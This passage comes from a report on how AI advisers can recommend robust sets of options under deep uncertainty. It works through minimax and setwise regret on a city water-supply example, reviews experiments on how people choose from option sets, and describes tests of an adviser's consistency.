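| B and C: reservoir, leak repair | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| A and B: intake, reservoir | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| C and D: leak repair, desalination | 60 | 15 | 0 | 60 |

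The best pair is the intake and desalination. It leaves out the reservoir, which was the minimax-regret choice when the city could have only one option. The intake and desalination have much larger regrets on their own, 110 and 80 million, but each does well where the other fails.

A compromise option is valuable when the adviser can name only one option, but it may waste a place on a longer list. In an example from *Efficient Exact Computation of Setwise Minimax Regret for Interactive Preference Elicitation* (Toffano, Viappiani and Wilson, 2021), three products score 4 and 4, 2 and 10, and 10 and 2 on two criteria. The balanced product is the safest single recommendation for a user whose priorities are unknown, with a largest regret of 6. But a list of the two lopsided products has no regret, because every possible user would like one of them at least as much as the balanced one.

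Averaging over the possible futures leads to the same pair, the intake and desalination. If the council could always pick the better of the two for the future that occurs, it would earn an expected 82 million dollars at the original probabilities, close to the 83.5 million it would earn by choosing among all four options. With the intake and the reservoir, the two options with the highest expected values, it would earn an expected 73.5 million.

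Like ordinary regret, setwise regret can change when someone adds an unserious option. If the adviser adds the oversized desalination complex, the best pair becomes the intake and the complex. Because setwise regret favors specialists, it tends to select extreme options, so removing unserious ones first matters even more than it does with ordinary regret.

### Who can tell which case is true

Viappiani and Boutilier developed the measure for recommender systems, where the uncertainty is about the user's preferences. A system that recommends cars lacks information about how much a buyer cares about fuel economy compared with engine size, but the buyer knows this, at least roughly. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the buyer will pick the right car from a list. In the water example, the uncertainty is about the climate, and nobody on the council can tell whether the intake or the desalination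 plant will suit the river in the 2060s.

Suppose the council tosses a coin to choose between the two. The expected payoffs are 60, 55 and 15 million dollars in the wet, middle and dry futures, so the largest expected regret is 55 million, compared with 50 million for building the reservoir. A coin that chose desalination 58% of the time would lower this to 46 million, but the city builds only once, and that figure is an average over many tosses.

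Partial knowledge helps quickly. If the city's hydrologist can tell a wet future from a dry one with a probability q of being right, and the council follows that advice, the largest expected regret is:

110 × (1 − q) million dollars, for q between 50% and about 86%

This falls below the reservoir's 50 million once the hydrologist is right more than 55% of the time. It falls below the 35 million of option F, the reservoir with a desalination site in reserve, at 68%, assuming F's monitoring works. These thresholds are low, but they only concern averages, and a council that can't risk being wrong should require the hydrologist to be right more often.

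A covering set is suitable when the person can resolve the uncertainty, for example because it depends on their own values or on local knowledge that the adviser lacks. If nobody can resolve it yet, a robust option or an adaptive pathway is better.

The council's dispute about the river is a resolvable uncertainty. Suppose everyone expects the middle future. Given the summer flows assumed earlier, only the reservoir and desalination are then worth considering. One of them is best whatever value the council puts on the river, so showing both leaves no regret. Desalination earns 15 million dollars less than the reservoir but leaves 30 percentage points more flow, so the council should choose it if each point is worth more than half a million dollars.

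Most real decisions involve both kinds of uncertainty. The adviser can then find the most robust option for each set of values and show a list that covers the values. Suppose the council values each percentage point of summer flow at 1 million dollars, and the flows are the same in every climate. Leak repair, which leaves 90% of the flow, is then worth 40 + 90 = 130 million in every future, and its largest regret is 30 million, compared with 40 million for desalination, 80 million for the reservoir and 150 million for the intake. Repeating the calculation for other values gives this:

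| Value of one percentage point of summer flow | Option with the smallest largest regret |
|---|---|
| Less than $0.14 million | Reservoir |
| $0.14 million to $1.25 million | Leak repair |
| More than $1.25 million | Desalination |

The adviser can show these three options. The council only has to decide how much it cares about the river, since each option already accounts for the uncertain climate.

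### A good list is also a good question

When the council picks an option, the adviser also learns something about what the council values. In the version with only the middle future, choosing desalination over the reservoir shows that the council values a point of flow at half a million dollars or more. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, under certain conditions, the best list of a given length to recommend is also the best list of that length for learning about the person's preferences, so the adviser doesn't have to trade one aim against the other.

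The adviser scores a question by its least helpful answer. For each possible answer, it finds the single recommendation with the smallest worst-case regret, given what that answer would reveal. The question's score is the largest of these regrets.

To see why the result holds, imagine that the three columns of the water table are three types of client, and that each client knows their own type. The adviser asks whether the client prefers the intake or the reservoir:

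1. Only the "wet" type prefers the intake, so after that answer the adviser recommends the intake, with no regret.
2. The "middle" and "dry" types prefer the reservoir. After that answer, the best single recommendation is desalination, with a regret of at most 15 million dollars. The question therefore scores 15.
3. Now replace each option in the question with the recommendation it led to. The new list is the intake and desalination, and its setwise max regret is 5 million.

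The new list can never leave more regret than the old question did, because the client can always pick the option the adviser would have recommended, and sometimes the list includes a better one. Any question can be turned into a list this way, so no question can leave less regret than the best list. However, the options in an informative question don't always make a good final list. "Reservoir or leak repair?" is as informative as "intake or desalination?", since each scores 5, but a final list of the reservoir and leak repair leaves a regret of 30 million.

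An adviser can therefore ask and advise at the same time by showing its best list. The client can either accept an option or pick a favourite and ask for a better list. Replacing options like this is also a fast way to build a list. In a test with 506 options in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011), finding the best question directly took two weeks and finding the best list took two days, while repeated replacement took 0.05 seconds. The fast method can get stuck on a list that isn't the best. An adviser with 20 options hardly needs this method, because there are only 4,845 possible lists of four and a computer can score them all.

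The theorem covers only the next question, so an adviser that plans to ask several may do better with a different first question. Measuring real preferences can take many questions. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) needed about 40 comparisons per person to learn how people weigh the goals of a heart transplant system. They asked participants to compare overall results, such as deaths on the waiting list, rather than choose which of two patients should get a heart. The water adviser can do the same by asking residents about summer flow and days of water restrictions, which they understand better than the merits of a desalination plant. Participants could also explain their answers in words, but none of the language-model methods that used these explanations predicted choices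 more accurately than a simple weighted sum of the goals.

### When people pick the wrong option

The theorem assumes that people always pick the option that is best for them. Viappiani and Boutilier also considered two kinds of mistake. In the first, people have the same small chance of picking each wrong option. The theorem still holds if the adviser may show fewer options than the maximum, because each extra option adds to the chance of a mistake.

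The second kind is more realistic. People often confuse options that are nearly equal and seldom confuse very different ones. Viappiani and Boutilier describe this with the same formula that Helzner used for language models' choices, with γ in place of α. The best list is now only close to the best question. They prove a limit on the average loss from such slips, which depends only on γ and the number of options, k:

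largest average loss from slips = L((k − 1) / e) ÷ γ

Here L(x) is the number that gives x when multiplied by e raised to its own power. Suppose a council member who compares two options 10 million dollars apart picks the better one 73% of the time, which makes γ 0.1 per million. The limits for the water example, in millions of dollars, are then:

| Options shown | Best list | Setwise max regret | Most that slips can add | Total |
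|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | A, D | 5 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 | A, B, D | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The second option helps a great deal, the third helps a little, and the fourth adds only a chance of error. With ten options, the limit on slips would be about 11 million, so a longer list is justified only if it covers something new.

All these figures assume that the person knows the true case and only slips when choosing. In this formula, such slips become rare as the gap between options grows. A council that misjudges the future climate makes a different kind of error, which doesn't become less likely just because more money is at stake. The theorem's guarantees don't cover that error.

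### Narrowing the futures first

The adviser can also shorten the list of futures before choosing an option. One way to do this is conformal prediction, which turns a model's forecast into a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The size of the set depends on how well the model's forecasts matched known outcomes in past cases.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, worked out how a cautious person should use such sets. This person wants the highest payoff they can count on with a given probability, which financiers call value at risk. The paper proves that someone who knows only the set should choose the option with the best worst payoff inside it. This is Wald's maximin rule, applied only to the outcomes in the set rather than to all possible outcomes. The paper also proves that if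 the set is well designed, a cautious person loses nothing by ignoring the rest of the forecast. People who maximise expected value instead need calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time.

Kiyani and colleagues show that the best set depends on the payoffs. It contains the futures in which the chosen option delivers the payoff the adviser promised. Suppose the probabilities are the original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the council wants to be 75% sure of its payoff. The wet and middle futures together have a probability of 80%, so the adviser can leave out the dry one. Within that set, the worst payoffs are 60 million dollars for the intake, 65 million for the reservoir, 40 million for leak repair and 20 million for desalination. The reservoir is therefore the best choice, with an 80% probability of paying at least 65 million. If the council wants to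 be 90% sure, the adviser can't leave out any future, and the best choice is leak repair, with a worst payoff of 40 million.

These two options are sensible to show together, because the council can decide for itself how much assurance it wants. But the adviser has to explain what happens in the future that the 75% calculation leaves out. The rule ignores everything outside the set, so the calculation would be the same even if the reservoir lost a billion dollars in a dry future.

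The method's guarantee requires the past cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A river that is drying up breaks this condition, since the dry years come late. The guarantee is also an average over cases. A method that covers the truth in 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones is 90% reliable overall if nine cases in ten are easy, but a client with a hard case would be badly misled. Kiyani and colleagues note that their results extend to guarantees for separate groups of cases, and *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) is about guarantees that hold for each action.

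Conformal prediction therefore suits the water company's 400 pumps, for which the company has years of similar records, much better than it suits the choice of a new plant. Kiyani and colleagues tested their version on medical diagnosis and recommendation systems, where many similar cases come up. It produced higher payoffs than earlier versions while keeping the promised level of safety.

### What developers ask of their models

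A designer who builds an adviser on a commercial model also has to consider how the developer wants that model to behave. OpenAI describes this in a public document, the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

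In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines the person's agency. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual choice as a choice they have already made. An adviser that silently dropped desalination because it expected the council to refuse the cost would violate this principle. Mowshowitz also reports that the model should cover the different readings of an ambiguous request if possible, which is close to the idea of a covering set.

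These principles allow a system to recommend one option, as long as the user can see the alternatives and the reasons. They don't specify how many options to show or how to rank them. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them little help with difficult cases such as a choice between a reservoir and a healthy river. By his comparison, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue more than rules of action, so a designer who uses Claude also has to supply the details of the display.

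Written principles also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A designer who wants every answer to include alternatives should therefore have ordinary code check for them.

### Laying out the answer

When no single option is clearly best, two to four are usually enough. Each should be the best choice for some view that the person might actually hold, and the adviser should state what it assumes and where it fails. For the council, which disagrees about the river and has to commit now, the list could look like this:

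| Option | Choose it if | What it relies on | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | A point of summer flow is worth less than $0.14 million to you | River flow and demand staying near today's levels | Earns $20 million in a dry future, $50 million less than desalination |
| Leak repair | A point is worth $0.14 million to $1.25 million | Savings that are the same in any climate | Earns $60 million less than the river intake in a wet future |
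| Desalination | A point is worth more than $1.25 million | Affordable electricity | Earns $20 million in a wet future, and $60 million less in any future if electricity prices double |

The adviser should then say which option it would choose and by what rule, because a list alone leaves the council with the hardest part, which is choosing. It could write: "If you can't agree on what the river is worth, I would choose leak repair. I tested values from zero to $2 million per percentage point of summer flow in all three climates, and leak repair was never more than $60 million worse than the best option. Desalination was up to $80 million worse, and the reservoir up to $110 million."

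It should also explain what it left out. The intake isn't on the list because it is never the most robust choice, whatever the river is worth. A council member with good evidence of a wet future would still want to know about the intake, since it would earn 30 million dollars more than the reservoir if that future came. One sentence is enough, such as "I left out the river intake, which is the most profitable option if the climate turns wet but loses 40 million dollars if it turns dry."

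The order of the options also needs care, given how much reversing it changed ChatGPT's answers to business dilemmas. The adviser can sort them by something the council can see, such as the value of the river in this table, and should use the same units and level of detail for each. An adviser who writes three paragraphs about the reservoir and one line about leak repair is in effect making a second recommendation without giving a reason for it.

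## How people decide when given a set of options

The council now has a short list of options and the conditions under which each is best. The calculations behind it assume that people choose fairly sensibly from what they see. Experiments only partly support this assumption. Sets of options helped players of a wildfire game but made no measurable difference to doctors treating sepsis, who did best with a single recommendation.

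### Fewer choices in a wildfire game

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 1,600 people recruited online each played ten rounds of a firefighting game. Players try to save as much as possible of a forest made up of a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire then spreads at random to some of the healthy tiles next to it.

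An AI agent that had practised on 150,000 simulated games scored every burning tile, and a program rescaled the scores so that the best tile had 1 and the worst had 0. Players could click a tile only if it passed this test:

score of the tile + a small random boost ≥ 1 − width

All other burning tiles looked faded, and players could not select them. At a width of 0, players could usually select only the AI's top choice, so they had to copy the AI. At a width of 1, they could select any burning tile, which is the same as playing without help. Players did best at widths between 0.08 and 0.12, where their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people playing alone and 2.31% higher than the AI's.

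The reward counts the tiles that catch fire, so for every 10 tiles that people lost alone, they lost about 7 with the system, and the AI lost about 7.2 by itself. Most of the improvement came from the AI, and a designer who cared only about saving trees could let it play alone with little loss. Still, people using the system did slightly better than the AI, even though the AI was much better at the game than they were.

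The 2.31% advantage over the AI is less certain than the 30%. The study used the same games to pick the best width and to measure its advantage, so some of that advantage may be luck, as in the optimizer's curse. Several other widths also beat the AI, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

Finding the right width took a lot of play. Straitouri and colleagues tried about 40 widths in 400 games each. They also designed a search that needs fewer games:

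1. Split the range of widths in half and test the midpoint of each half.
2. Drop any interval that does clearly worse than the best one.
3. Split the remaining intervals in half and repeat, with more games per test.

The search works because the researchers proved that a small change in width can change the average result only a little. The water company could tune a shortlist of pump repairs this way, since it would soon see which repairs worked, but a city that builds one plant couldn't, because it has no series of results to learn from.

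At the original probabilities and a width of 0.1, the rule would also limit the council to the river intake and the reservoir, which both do badly in a dry future.

### Lists of possible labels

Many experiments on option sets use classification tasks, in which people pick the right label for a picture or a text. The sets often come from conformal prediction, which can also shorten the adviser's list of possible futures.

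Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered trial with three such tasks:

| Task | Labels to choose from | AI's first choice is right | Average size of conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object photographed from an odd angle | 20 | 83.3% | 1.68 |
| Name the emotion in a Reddit comment | 10 | 67.2% | 2.49 |
| Say what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to | 10 | 91.1% | 1.82 |

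Some people had no help, some always saw the AI's top three labels, and some saw conformal sets, which were short when the AI was confident and longer when it was not. The two kinds of list contained the right label about equally often, and people could choose a label that wasn't listed. In all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with the conformal sets than with the fixed lists of three. People with conformal sets were not always faster than people without help.

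The length of a list can therefore show whether a decision is close or easy. An adviser that always shows three options hides this difference. But the trial by Cresswell and colleagues had no group that saw only the AI's first choice, so it doesn't show that a set is better than a single answer.

Dongping Zhang and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, in an online experiment on labelling images. On easy images, people did no better with conformal sets than with a single label or a fixed list, and sometimes did worse. The sets had some advantage on images unlike those the AI had learned from, especially when the sets were small. This fits the earlier advice to give a plain recommendation when the choice is easy and to save lists for cases the adviser may not be able to judge well.

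Part of the difficulty is that a set comes without a rule for choosing within it. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions remotely. Suppose the set for one patient contains melanoma and psoriasis. With a reliable probability for each, the doctor could weigh the chance of melanoma against the harm of missing it. With only the set, the doctor has to invent a strategy. One doctor might plan for the worst case, while another might pick whichever condition they saw last week. The adviser's table for the council avoids some of this trouble because it includes when to choose each option.

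Hullman and colleagues, like Helzner, object to grading decisions by their results. They add that accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. A gain in labelling accuracy is therefore weak evidence about decisions where one mistake costs $110 million and another costs $5 million.

With several experts, an adviser can also use the set to decide whose opinion to count. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, tested a method that drops experts whose first answer is outside the set and favours those whose past record makes their answer credible. It performed better than choosing experts at random or siding with the majority. However, the test was a simulation using labels that people had given earlier, without seeing any set. Paat and Shen assumed that removing some labels leaves a person's relative preferences among the others unchanged,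 but real people may react differently when they see a shortlist. Under that assumption, someone who would choose "cat" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "deer" 10% would choose "cat" two thirds of the time once "deer" was removed.

### Doctors who did best with one recommendation

The strongest evidence against simply showing people a set of options comes from intensive care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians how they would treat difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each case offered 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every combination beforehand, and the researchers counted a decision as optimal if it had the top rating for that case.

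The AI estimated each treatment's death rate from similar past patients. Its advice took one of three forms, and each physician also decided one case without help:

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

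Only the difference between physicians who saw a single recommendation and those who saw options to avoid was statistically significant. The single-recommendation group also did 8.4 percentage points better than the group that saw options to consider, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The trial therefore doesn't prove that one answer is better than a set, but it is evidence against the researchers' expectation that a set would be the safer way to present advice from an unreliable adviser.

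The AI in this trial was worse than the people it advised, whereas the AI in the wildfire game was much better. If software had limited the physicians to the AI's two or three options, their share of optimal decisions might have fallen to about 31%. A designer should therefore restrict people to a set only after showing that the AI chooses better than they do on the cases in question. An average over all cases can mislead. Sivaraman and colleagues used the records of 6,928 patients to estimate that the AI's treatments were better overall than those the original doctors had chosen, but not in complex cases, where doctors most want help.

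The physicians overcame bad recommendations mostly by adapting them. When the single recommendation was poor, they tended to choose a treatment one step away, such as the same amount of fluid with a different use of blood pressure drugs. These neighbouring treatments were usually much better than more distant ones. Physicians who saw a list were less discerning. They chose something on it 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for physicians without advice, and the increase was about the same whether the list was good or bad.

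The physicians' comments offer some clues about why, though only a handful of people made them. Some wrote that the AI made them think harder about the patient, and most of these had seen a single recommendation. Most of those who complained about conflicting suggestions had seen the options to consider, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

The options to consider were the treatments with the lowest estimated death rates. The AI did not choose them to suit different views of the patient, as it would for a covering set, so the trial tested a fairly weak kind of list. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting the user open more options. For the council, the recommendation to repair leaks would go at the top, with the table of three options below it.

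### How many options, and in what order

Sets can also change how willing people are to leave their current plan. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 American doctors two cases. In one, a patient with back pain asks for three more days of the opioid oxycodone, and an alert suggests an anti-inflammatory drug instead. In the other, a doctor is about to refer a patient with hip pain to a surgeon and could also try a new anti-inflammatory drug. Some doctors saw one alternative drug and others saw two or more:

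| Case | Chose an alternative when shown one | When shown two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Both | 44.0% | 62.1% |

This contradicts a well-known earlier experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, in which adding a second drug to the hip case lowered the share of doctors who chose an alternative from 47% to 28%. They thought the harder choice had led doctors to stay with the existing plan.

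Altinger and colleagues measured whether doctors switched, and they wrote the cases so that staying with the plan was also reasonable. The result therefore shows that option sets influence people, but not whether they improve decisions. It also suggests that an adviser could steer people by accident, because listing more drugs with much the same risks and benefits as the first made doctors more likely to choose a drug of that kind. Similarly, listing two nearly identical reservoirs might make the council more likely to build one. Listing more than two drugs had no further effect in the back pain case, where the figures for two, three and four drugs were 55%, 59% and 55%, though each group had fewer than 70 doctors.

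The way options are grouped also affects what people choose. Altinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Tannenbaum and co-authors that listed aggressive treatments together on one line and gave each preferred treatment its own line. With this grouping, doctors were 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive treatment. An adviser that gives every version of a reservoir its own row, but puts "other sources" in a single row, could similarly push the council toward a reservoir.

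The usual argument against long lists is choice overload, the idea that too many options make people choose badly or not at all. In the best-known experiment, published by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper in 2000, shoppers could taste jams at a display of either 6 or 24. About 30% of those who stopped at the small display bought a jar, compared with 3% at the large one. The effect often did not appear in later experiments. When Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 of them in 2010, the average effect was close to zero, with large differences between experiments.

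In a 2015 meta-analysis, Alexander Chernev and colleagues looked for the causes of those differences and found that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or people have to choose rather than just browse. All four conditions apply to the council, which has to choose between complicated projects and disagrees about the river. Two to four options is far fewer than 24 jams, but each water project takes much more effort to understand than a jar of jam.

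The order of a list can influence people even when it means nothing. The National Bureau of Economic Research used to email its new papers to economists in an essentially arbitrary order. Daniel Feenberg and colleagues found in 2017 that readers were about 30% more likely to view, download and cite the paper at the top. Defaults, which take effect unless someone objects, can have an even stronger effect. In a 2003 online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 42% of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82% remained donors when they had to opt out. Defaults matter more as AI systems begin to act on their own advice, because an AI adviser that drafts the contract for the reservoir while the council is still deciding makes the reservoir the default.

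People can also get a set of opinions from several AI systems. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five didn't improve accuracy further. When the advisers all agreed, people tended to follow them too readily. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to go along, while wide disagreement confused people.

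If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority will be right 78% of the time. With five advisers, that rises to 84%. Real AI advisers are less independent. Most of the language models that Romasanta and colleagues tested gave the same answers to business dilemmas, so if a council asks five models and all five recommend a reservoir, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from five independent advisers.

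### Scenarios instead of forecasts

An adviser can present the same options with different information about the future. It could give the council each option's expected value under the best available probabilities, or show how each option performs in the wet, middle and dry futures.

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) compared these two approaches in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. They asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore a large and varied set of strategies. The tool presented the uncertainty to one group as a forecast and to the other as scenarios. Forecasts meant best-estimate probabilities, according to the Center for Climate Systems Research's project description, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*.

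Both groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but people who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

The researchers had set out to test a slightly different benefit. According to the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' *Subaward*, another description of the project, earlier work suggested that scenarios help people restructure a decision by designing additional and adaptive options. In the experiment, however, scenarios changed which strategy people chose much more than how they searched.

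Robust strategies are the better choice mainly when the probability estimates are unreliable. The experiment therefore supports showing scenarios when nobody trusts the estimates, but it does not support showing them in every case.

There are few other experiments to check this against. Phadnis et al. (2017) searched the literature on scenario planning and found only three experiments that tested its effect on managers' judgment, all of which used students as participants. Two examined whether scenarios make people more or less confident and reached opposite conclusions. The third found that scenarios made people less influenced by how a choice was worded and led them to rate their own decisions more highly, though these ratings don't show that the decisions were better.

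### An adviser that argues for the other choice

A set is useful only if people are willing to consider options they don't already favour. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found some willingness of this kind. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, a parent has to choose between a promotion and more time with their children. For someone who puts family first, the advisers would argue as follows:

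| What matches the person's values | Advice | Share who would ask this adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons only | Take the promotion, because the money will help you care for your children | 40% |
| Decision and reasons | Keep the family time, because being there is how you care for them | 31% |
| Decision only | Keep the family time, because it leaves you free for a bigger offer later | 29% |

The most popular adviser shared people's reasons but recommended the opposite decision. People may have wanted to hear the best case for the other side in terms they cared about. But Park and colleagues inferred the "matching" decision from the questionnaire rather than asking people what they would do, so some people may have preferred the adviser that recommended what they already wanted. They also measured which adviser people liked, which doesn't show whether its advice was good.

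The preference faded when people considered giving the advisers new tasks, where none of the three was reliably the favourite. The share of people who wanted no adviser rose from 12% when they would only consult it to 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them.

An adviser can use this finding when it presents a set of options. A council member who cares most about the river may already favour desalination before the meeting. The adviser could point out that leak repair leaves just as much water in the river, and the member is more likely to consider that than an argument about regret.

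People may also dislike being unable to choose an option outside the set. Park and colleagues cite research showing that restricting people's choices can make a task feel less meaningful and less their own, even when they perform better. The score in the wildfire game doesn't measure this effect. A council would probably object more strongly than a player, since choosing is its job.

### The missing experiment

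None of these experiments has people use a set of options from a language model to answer an open strategic question without agreed probabilities. A simulator scores the wildfire game, the labelling tasks have right answers, and specialists graded the sepsis treatments. The fishery experiment comes closest to deep uncertainty, but its participants used a decision tool built for the study. Both groups could also explore many strategies, so the experiment did not compare a set of options with a single answer.

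Recent experiments with language models do not compare recommending a set of options with recommending a single one. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), people build a pension portfolio, see one recommended by GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, and may then revise their own. The experiment varies how cautious the recommendation is and whether it comes with an explanation. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people choose among four or five ways to handle a financial problem, with explanations written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the options are equally good by design, so an adviser could sensibly show both, but the experiment examines what happens when the AI declines to advise.

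*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) is closer to this report's question in one respect, because some of its 290 participants got a recommendation while others explored the evidence and its uncertainty without one. However, they were judging whether a theme was present in a text. That question has a definite answer that a reader can check by rereading the text, and there is no such check for the climate of the 2060s.

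The sepsis trial is probably the best guide so far to how a council would use an AI adviser's list, because it combined hard cases, an adviser that was often wrong and professionals who had information the adviser lacked. The main difference is that each decision covered only the next four hours of treatment, after which a doctor could change it.

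## Testing an AI adviser that offers robust options

Nobody has run the missing experiment, so a designer has to test each adviser to see whether its options help. Trials with people are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to start with tests that need only a computer and recruit people only for advisers that pass.

### Scoring the advice on unseen futures

The tester asks the adviser for a recommendation and then scores the recommendation in futures the adviser has not seen. Some of these futures should come from a model with a different structure, because futures from the adviser's own model can't reveal errors in its equations. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* does this in climate policy by sampling structural differences between models of the climate and the economy.

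Three figures cover most of what a user needs to know:

- mean regret over the unseen futures
- tail regret, which is the average regret in the worst tenth of them
- the share of futures in which the option meets the user's threshold

In the water example, suppose the tester has a second model in which floods carry silt into the reservoir, reducing its earnings in a wet future from 70 million dollars to 20 million. Three climates and two models give six futures. The table uses a threshold of 30 million dollars and measures tail regret over the worst third of the futures, because a tenth of six is less than one future.

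| Answer | Mean regret | Tail regret | Futures that meet the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value answer: river intake | 38 | 110 | 67% |
| Minimax-regret answer: reservoir | 35 | 65 | 50% |
| Option picked at random | 36 | 79 | 71% |
| Adviser under test: leak repair | 38 | 60 | 100% |

These answers have nearly the same mean regret, though a random pick's is slightly lower than the intake's. The adviser that chose leak repair does best on the other two measures. The reservoir also looks worse than in the original table, because its largest regret has risen from 50 to 80 million dollars.

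A random pick is a useful baseline because it shows how easy the problem is. The tester should also compare the adviser with a human analyst who gets the same documents, and record how long each takes.

All six futures belong to one decision, which the adviser may have got right by luck. Adding a thousand more futures would measure the quality of that one choice more precisely, but the tester needs many different problems to see whether the adviser can do it again. If the adviser and the expected-value answer were equally good, the adviser would win at least 6 problems out of 10 about 38% of the time, but at least 60 out of 100 only 3% of the time. The problems should be new, or at least have new numbers, because a language model may have learned the published answers to standard ones such as the polluted lake problem.

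### Asking the same question in different ways

The next tests check whether the recommendation changes when it shouldn't. The tester can restate the odds as losses instead of gains, reverse the order of the options, or add an option that is worse than another in every future. Language models give varying answers to identical questions, so the tester should also repeat the original question and count only the changes beyond that variation.

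The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* from CSIS, an American think tank, shows how to do this on a large scale. The researchers wrote 400 multiple-choice scenarios about "Actor A" and "Actor B", then swapped in the names of real countries, which produced 66,473 observations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Llama model, both now old, were more likely to recommend escalation to France and Britain than to the other countries shown. That may be reasonable, since a country's name carries information about its army and allies. Someone testing a water adviser could swap the names of two cities with the same climate and finances, where any change in the advice would be harder to defend.

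An adviser that recommended leak repair to everyone would pass all of these tests. The tester therefore also has to change something that matters, such as the price of electricity, and check that the advice changes when it should.

In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) work out what an adviser's recommendations from different menus reveal about its preferences. They allow for an adviser that misreads a menu, for example by recommending a paper from a political science journal when someone asks for one from the economics literature. They require only that adding options to a menu never makes the adviser overlook an option it considered before. The adviser recommends its favourite among the options it considers.

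Suppose the adviser recommends leak repair from a list of the reservoir, leak repair and desalination, but recommends the reservoir when the intake is added. It must still have considered leak repair in the longer list, so it prefers the reservoir to leak repair. Kops and Tsakas prove that a set of recommendations fits their model if and only if the preferences inferred in this way never form a cycle.

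An adviser that correctly applies minimax regret can fail this test. It recommends leak repair from the three-option menu, the reservoir from all four options, and leak repair again after someone adds the oversized desalination complex. The first change implies that it prefers the reservoir to leak repair, and the second implies the opposite. Circular preferences are therefore evidence of an error only if the adviser claims to use a rule that ignores the rest of the menu, such as choosing the option with the highest worst payoff. If it claims to use minimax regret, the tester should recalculate the regrets for each menu and check the recommendations against them.

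Passing the test does not show that the adviser shares the user's priorities, because several rankings may fit the same recommendations. Kops and Tsakas give an example with three options in which the answers show that the adviser ranks the first above the second, but the third could be anywhere in the ranking. The adviser's advice could match the user's preferences on every menu even if its own ranking differed from the user's.

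Fully identifying the adviser's ranking requires stronger conditions. One is that the adviser gives different answers to different single-option menus, which reveals how it reads each menu. A tester can offer the reservoir alone and see whether the adviser recommends it. The strictest condition, which is standard in economics, is that if the adviser recommends leak repair when the reservoir is available, it must never recommend the reservoir when leak repair is available. An adviser that meets this condition and recommends only options on the menu behaves as if it reads every menu correctly and has one fixed ranking.

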